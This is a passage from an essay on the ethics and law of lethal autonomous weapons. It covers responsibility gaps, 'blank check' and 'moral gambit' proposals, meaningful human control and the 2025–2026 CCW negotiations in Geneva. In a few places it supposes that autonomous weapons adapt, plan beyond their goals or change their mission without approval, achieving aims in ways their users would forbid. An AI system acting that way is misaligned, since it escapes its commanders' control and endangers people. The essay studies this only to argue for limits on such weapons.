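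These results suggest that giving orders weakens a person's sense of having acted, but also that people commanding a robot may accept more responsibility, perhaps because they have nobody to share it with. Volunteers giving shocks in a laboratory also differ greatly from trained officers who expect an inquiry.

Oimann and Salatino do not think that a weak feeling of responsibility excuses anyone. Armies already hold officers responsible for human subordinates, whether or not the officers feel responsible. They worry that commanders might send machines more readily because a machine would be a convenient scapegoat. That worry is reasonable if many people are willing to blame a robot, as Kneer and Christen's results suggest. It is a reason for an army to name a responsible officer before an operation begins.

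### Accepting the blame in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accept Sparrow's premises about the programmers and the machine, and agree that simply assigning the blame to the officer is unfair. They propose instead that a president or general volunteer to take the blame for whatever the robots do, by signing a "blank check" beforehand. Signing would be a condition of holding the office, in return for its prestige. The signatory would also get the praise if the robots behaved well.

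The person who signed would be responsible for the surrendering soldiers' deaths and could be punished for them, even with no other causal link to them. Champagne and Tonkens admit that this resembles scapegoating, but they think informed consent makes it fair. They compare the signer to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the crew's actions as part of the job. A leader who expected to be punished would have a strong reason to insist on safe robots. If nobody would sign, the army should not use them. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse the weapons. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since the answers might be enough to stop development.

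Consent removes some of the unfairness to the officer, but it does not make the officer deserve the blame. If a parent sincerely offered to go to prison in place of a guilty son, a court that accepted would still be punishing the wrong person. The blank check works better as a rule about who must answer for what the weapon does. Even then, the consent is doubtful if an officer who refuses to sign loses the post. The officer also cannot consent on behalf of the enemy soldiers, who never agreed to the risk of being killed.

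Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard developed the idea in 2022 as a "moral gambit". Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, explains that they want responsibility to fall fairly on individuals who played a key part, rather than on office-holders as representatives of an organisation. Designers, developers and users would accept responsibility for a weapon's unpredictable behaviour, knowing the risk. Armies would have to support them with systems they can understand, good information and audits. But Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because with a lethal one people would be gambling with others' lives. On their view, nobody should have sent Sparrow's aircraft.

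Chomanski doubts that armies would enforce such a bargain. He cites the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to stop an attack by Islamic State, and later called it a tragic mistake. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary agreed. Chomanski also cites a 2014 report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, in which Amnesty International criticised a system that lets commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, even when their own judgement is in question.

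Humans carried out the Kabul strike, so a machine's autonomy does not explain why no one was punished. This weakens the claim that autonomous weapons create a new problem, but it is also a problem for every reply that relies on the chain of command. People in the chain of command could answer for a death, but the same hierarchy may decide not to make them.

If armies did enforce the bargain, Chomanski expects the opposite problem. Officers would avoid using autonomous weapons even when these would save lives, since people blame officials more for causing harm than for failing to prevent it. Chomanski compares this to a case at the US Food and Drug Administration in the early 1980s. A review team was ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to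 sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Chomanski's evidence from armies is weaker, consisting mainly of UN peacekeepers' reluctance to use force, which has several causes. Supporters of the blank check also want officers to feel some reluctance.

### Collective responsibility and institutional choice

Seumas Miller looks for responsibility in groups of people and in the design of institutions. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Miller argues that collective moral responsibility can help with the responsibility gap. Miller also argues that unpredictability need not rule out a weapon, even one that learns, if its use is restricted enough. HCSS's policy note *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025) says, as an example, that a weapon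 may be fairly predictable if it cannot learn during a mission.

Collective responsibility could mean that the army as a body is responsible for the surrendering soldiers' deaths. That would help with compensation and an apology, but relatives who want to know who killed the soldiers might not accept an institution as the answer. It could also mean that the people who designed, approved and used the weapon are responsible together, but then each must still have contributed something that makes blame fair. Miller, who appeals to collective responsibility, would still prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop, and would accept some with a human on the loop under strict conditions. He would therefore have banned Sparrow's aircraft if nobody was supervising it. A supervisor who had time to stop the attack would be an obvious candidate for blame.

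Lukas Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), goes further and says that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. In the chapter, published by a US defence department institute in Hawaii, Filler distinguishes traceability from accountability. Logs can show how a system reached its output, often better than a soldier's memory can, but someone still has to answer for the result. Filler warns that leaders may use software as a "moral car wash", to feel that the machine authorised the violence and they did not.

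Filler also gives the example of a ship's captain who loses the command because the crew negligently caused a collision while the captain was asleep. But losing a command is much less serious than being convicted of a war crime, and Filler says that the navy removes captains for failing to build a crew that can act responsibly without them. The example therefore supports making commanders answer for their organisations, though it does not show that they are guilty of everything that happens in them.

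Filler requires commanders to be able to explain when and why an AI system is reliable, and he forbids anyone to use one that they cannot reliably understand in the conditions where it will operate. In the surrender case, the chain of command would be to blame for ignoring that rule. Filler avoids Sparrow's responsibility gap partly by forbidding the kind of weapon that would create it. The two disagree about whether the gap is inherent in the technology, but both would have opposed deploying this aircraft.

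For less exotic systems, the institutional choice may be made well above the officer who is held responsible. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes commanders who must take command responsibility for AI target recommendations from systems they did not build. Such an officer can refuse a doubtful recommendation, but needs superiors who have obtained the test results and allowed enough time to check it. If the superiors have not done so, a rule that the commander is always responsible protects them by putting the blame on the officer.

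## What would make human control meaningful, and what have states agreed?

By the time an officer sees a recommended target, someone has decided what kinds of thing are worth attacking. Armed forces make these decisions in a targeting process, which US doctrine divides into six stages. The commander states what the operation should achieve. Staff officers look for targets whose loss would help achieve it, check that attacking them would be lawful, and rank them in a list. Specialists work out which weapons would have the right effect and what harm they might do to civilians. The commander approves targets and assigns units to them. A unit plans and carries out each attack, after checking that nothing important has changed. Analysts assess the results and say whether a second attack is necessary.

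Suppose a commander wants to keep an armoured brigade from crossing a river. The staff could propose attacking the bridges, the brigade's fuel or its headquarters. Destroying the bridges might cut off a town's food, and striking the headquarters might kill the only person able to surrender the brigade. All three targets may be lawful, but they lead to different campaigns, and the staff choose between them well before anyone fires.

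In *The Strategic Robot Problem*, published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Roff (2014) complained that the debate had focused on whether robots could spare noncombatants and so neglected the targeting process. Roff argues that making target lists is inherently strategic, so handing it to a machine undermines the existing command structure. Even if the machine attacked only lawful targets, it could still wreck the commander's plan.

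Many autonomous weapons do not raise this problem. A munition that searches a fixed area for radar transmitters, for example, finds only targets of a type that people have already decided to attack. Decision-support software raises the problem more seriously, although it may not count as a weapon. If a program proposes 100 targets in a morning, an officer who approves each one controls the firing but has little say in the direction of the campaign. Commanders can keep more control over that direction by choosing the categories of target themselves and asking which candidates the program left out.

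### Predictable tools and trusted comrades

Control over a weapon also depends on whether its users can tell what it will do. Heather Roff and David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist, addressed this in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2018 and in a talk on the same theme. They distinguish two kinds of trust in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. Soldiers have "thin" trust in equipment when it is predictable and reliable in familiar conditions. They need "thick" trust in one another because training cannot cover every situation, and a soldier who understands why a comrade acts can guess what that comrade will do in a new one.

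Roff and Danks discuss machines, probably of the near future, that adapt to changing circumstances and plan beyond their immediate goal. Such a machine may do something new even in a familiar setting, so soldiers cannot rely on thin trust. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so they cannot work out its reasons as they would a comrade's. More autonomy therefore reduces trust, at least at first. The talk suggests that armies may need all of three remedies: a specialist handler, like those who work with military animals; training with the whole unit; and a development process that helps everyone understand the machine. The handler is an attractive idea, but a software update could make months of the handler's experience useless.

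For delegates to the UN talks in April 2016, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out what increases human control over any technology. In Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the elements are:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate;
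- timely human action, and the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The last three elements develop Article 36's 2013 requirements, and the first adds demands on the machine itself. Roff and Moyes point out that predictability also depends on the surroundings. A homing torpedo may be predictable in empty ocean but dangerous near a ferry route. They want people to build in control before a war, exercise it during attacks and enforce it afterwards. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they accept that when a weapon is faster than any person, "another system, process, or human" may have to intervene. The elements help an army compare two weapons, or two ways of using one, but they do not set a minimum level of control, because Roff and Moyes think that is a political decision.

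### A weapon that nobody is watching

Nathan Wood argued in 2025 that a weapon can extend its user's will even with humans out of the loop. For example, nobody supervises a Captor mine when it launches its torpedo, but sinking a submarine there is what the navy intended when it laid the mine. If control means that the result matches what the user intended, a supervisor may add little.

This is persuasive when the user can foresee what the weapon will meet. It is less persuasive for the planning machines that worry Roff and Danks, which might achieve the user's goal in a way the user would have forbidden. It also becomes less persuasive as time passes, because a mine can still be active after a ceasefire, when the navy that laid it no longer wants to sink ships.

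The philosopher Jovana Davidovic calls for separating the kinds of human role that the debate tends to conflate. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), Davidovic argues that people who demand control often fail to say what it is for, and that different purposes require different institutions. If the purpose is to prevent mistakes, an engineer who spends a year testing the weapon may achieve more than a tired supervisor with four seconds to react. If the purpose is to respect the person under attack, testing cannot replace someone's judgement that this person may be killed. Wood's account of control serves the first purpose much better than the second, which Sparrow came to care about most.

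### Two arguments that control does not settle

Some moral questions would remain even if everyone agreed on what control required. In *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2022), Erich Riesen defends autonomous weapons that can reliably follow the laws of war. Remote control already protects drone pilots from being killed, but they still have to kill, and may be traumatised or do wrong. Riesen thinks autonomous weapons would reduce these risks and could also make forms of non-lethal warfare possible, sparing enemy soldiers and civilians.

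On the first point, human control is part of the problem, because requiring a person to approve each attack gives someone back the burden of living with the result. But removing the pilot may only shift that burden to the officer who sends the weapon. If the officer feels nothing, Sharkey's worry about moral disengagement applies again.

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, published in the same journal in 2020, Wood accepts the advantages that supporters such as Arkin claim for autonomous weapons but argues that they count against making the weapons lethal. Soldiers often shoot because they might otherwise die. A robot with the advantages Arkin claims could wait, move closer, and disable or capture the enemy. Wood concludes that making it lethal would violate the principle of necessity, which forbids inflicting more harm than the military purpose requires. Close human supervision would not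 help, because the supervisor would be approving unnecessary deaths.

The argument is strongest for robots that attack soldiers on foot and much weaker for weapons that attack bombers or submarines, which an army can rarely stop without killing the crew. It also depends on having non-lethal weapons that work in battle. Riesen and Wood both see promise in non-lethal machines, but Riesen takes this as a reason to develop autonomous weapons, while Wood takes it as a reason not to let them kill.

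### The talks in Geneva

States took the subject to the CCW, which regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Arkin and Sharkey presented opposing cases at the first meeting, and Roff and Moyes wrote their paper for the third.

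In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under one, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. Another calls for accountability through, among other things, operating the weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". These principles rule out holding a machine accountable, but leave open which officer in the chain should be held accountable and what that officer must have known.

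In 2023 the members told the expert group to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which committed nobody to a treaty. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. The version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains this sentence on control: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law, especially humanitarian law. States "should" provide it through measures that include:

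- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- no significant change to the mission by the system without human intervention, including through machine learning;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or for it to disable itself;
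- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

The draft does not require a person to approve each target. Its limit on the number of engagements comes closest to Article 36's demand for control "over individual attacks", although a commander could authorise several engagements at once. Its ban on unapproved changes to the mission would rule out Roff's robots that rewrite their own objectives, and probably Sparrow's vengeful aircraft.

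On responsibility, the draft repeats the phrase about the chain of human command and says that states "must ensure individual accountability". The campaign Stop Killer Robots replied in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability can be meaningful only if human control is meaningful too. Sparrow would agree, since a rule about accountability does not make it fair to blame the person held accountable.

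### Why the word order changed

The group's last session began on 31 August 2026. In a working paper that month, the ICRC (2026) was still discussing a draft that required "human judgement and control", but at the session the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the argument that followed.

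Israel said the old phrase encouraged people to think that humans must continuously control a weapon while it operates. It wanted to count judgements that people make earlier, when they design the weapon, set its limits and activate it. The United Kingdom argued that an army needs other controls besides human mechanisms, and that the critical thing is to keep human judgement in applying the law. Portugal objected that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but said they could accept the new one, because the paragraph still gave humans a part in control.

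The change matters because "human" now describes only the judgement, so a geographical limit in the software can count as control even if nobody is watching. Roff and Moyes had also allowed another system to intervene when humans are too slow, so the British position is closer to the campaigners' framework than the dispute suggests. Their framework, however, also calls for an identifiable person who could have acted.

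Some states resisted anything stronger, such as a proposed edit that would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore explained that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. According to the transcript, the ICRC also thought that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require humans to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. This view allows Wood's unwatched weapons if their users can anticipate and limit what the weapons do.

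By this stage, the bigger disagreement was over whether the practical limits would be binding. The ICRC called them a minimum and wanted to restore two that had been dropped from the draft. One limited the number of engagements, and the other restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a house that soldiers are using may be a civilian home again by the time the weapon strikes. Canada replied that the measures were not obligations and did not all have to be applied together.

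### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the report included a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On the day of adoption, Turkey had said it understood these words to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

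In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, Aurel Sari explains that the report covers any combination of weapons and technical components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without an operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that merely sends data to a missile battery. The report now requires only that they be "operating together". Sari warns that networked sensors and analytical software could therefore count as parts of an autonomous weapon, and might need legal review, just because they can contribute to an attack.

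Before adoption, the chair recorded a further understanding of this passage. If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular enemy formation, that formation is a "specific group of targets", and the weapon apparently falls outside the description. If they name only a class of targets and the system selects which members to attack, the weapon is covered. The drones that Moffett describes in Zaporizhzhia, which looked for fuel canisters, seem to be covered.

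This distinction depends on who chooses the targets, as Roff's argument would suggest, but it does not fully address Roff's concern. The description still excludes software that compiles a target list for a human to approve, if the human really intervenes before the attack.

### Four positions and one veto

The United States opposes new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. Its policy requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the government to decide what is appropriate.

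**Russia** takes a similar view of the law. At the preparatory meeting, it said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected the weapons to have large advantages. It still called human control important for complying with humanitarian law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

**China** supported further development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 working paper, it had described as "unacceptable" only weapons that combined several features, one of which was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Under that definition, including a way to stop a weapon could be enough to keep it legal.

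European states disagreed. Austria wanted immediate negotiations on a protocol. It complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the report at the last minute, and said another round of discussion would solve nothing. The United Kingdom praised the report and stressed the need to preserve consensus. Human Rights Watch agreed with Austria that the report fell short of the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

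Support for negotiating had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiations in September 2025, and over 70 did a year later. The campaign Stop Killer Robots reported a higher count during the Review Conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

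The fullest account of the conference is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Magnus Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty. He reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft contained the phrase "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the reference to prohibitions, and by 3.30 both were gone.

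The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, though he attributes the final objections to Russia. Either country can still veto a binding text when work resumes.

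### How much did the ethicists influence the text?

Some ethicists had access to the people who wrote the text that states agreed. Arkin and Sharkey addressed delegates, and Roff and Moyes wrote for them. By EuroISME's 2018 conference, Éric Germain had worked on the ethics of these weapons inside the French defence ministry for eight years. A post like that gives an ethicist a chance to influence a government's position, but we can't tell from it which advice the government took.

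The wording of the December draft, which cites no scholarship, is weaker evidence. Its limits on targets, time and area look like Schieman's advice to commanders, and its requirement that users understand the weapon's capabilities looks like Roff and Moyes's second element. But in 2021 the ICRC had already recommended that states adopt very similar limits, and it told the final session that the measures reflect existing military practice. Armies and the laws of war also had the idea of a responsible chain of command long before Schulzke or Schieman applied it to robots.

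The phrase "human control" is the best evidence of influence on states. Article 36 gave it a demanding meaning in 2013, and Moyes was still explaining it to CCW delegates three years later. States kept the phrase but dropped the word "meaningful". Elke Schwarz, who had questioned at EuroISME's 2018 conference whether such control was possible, told Løvold that the November result was a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life".
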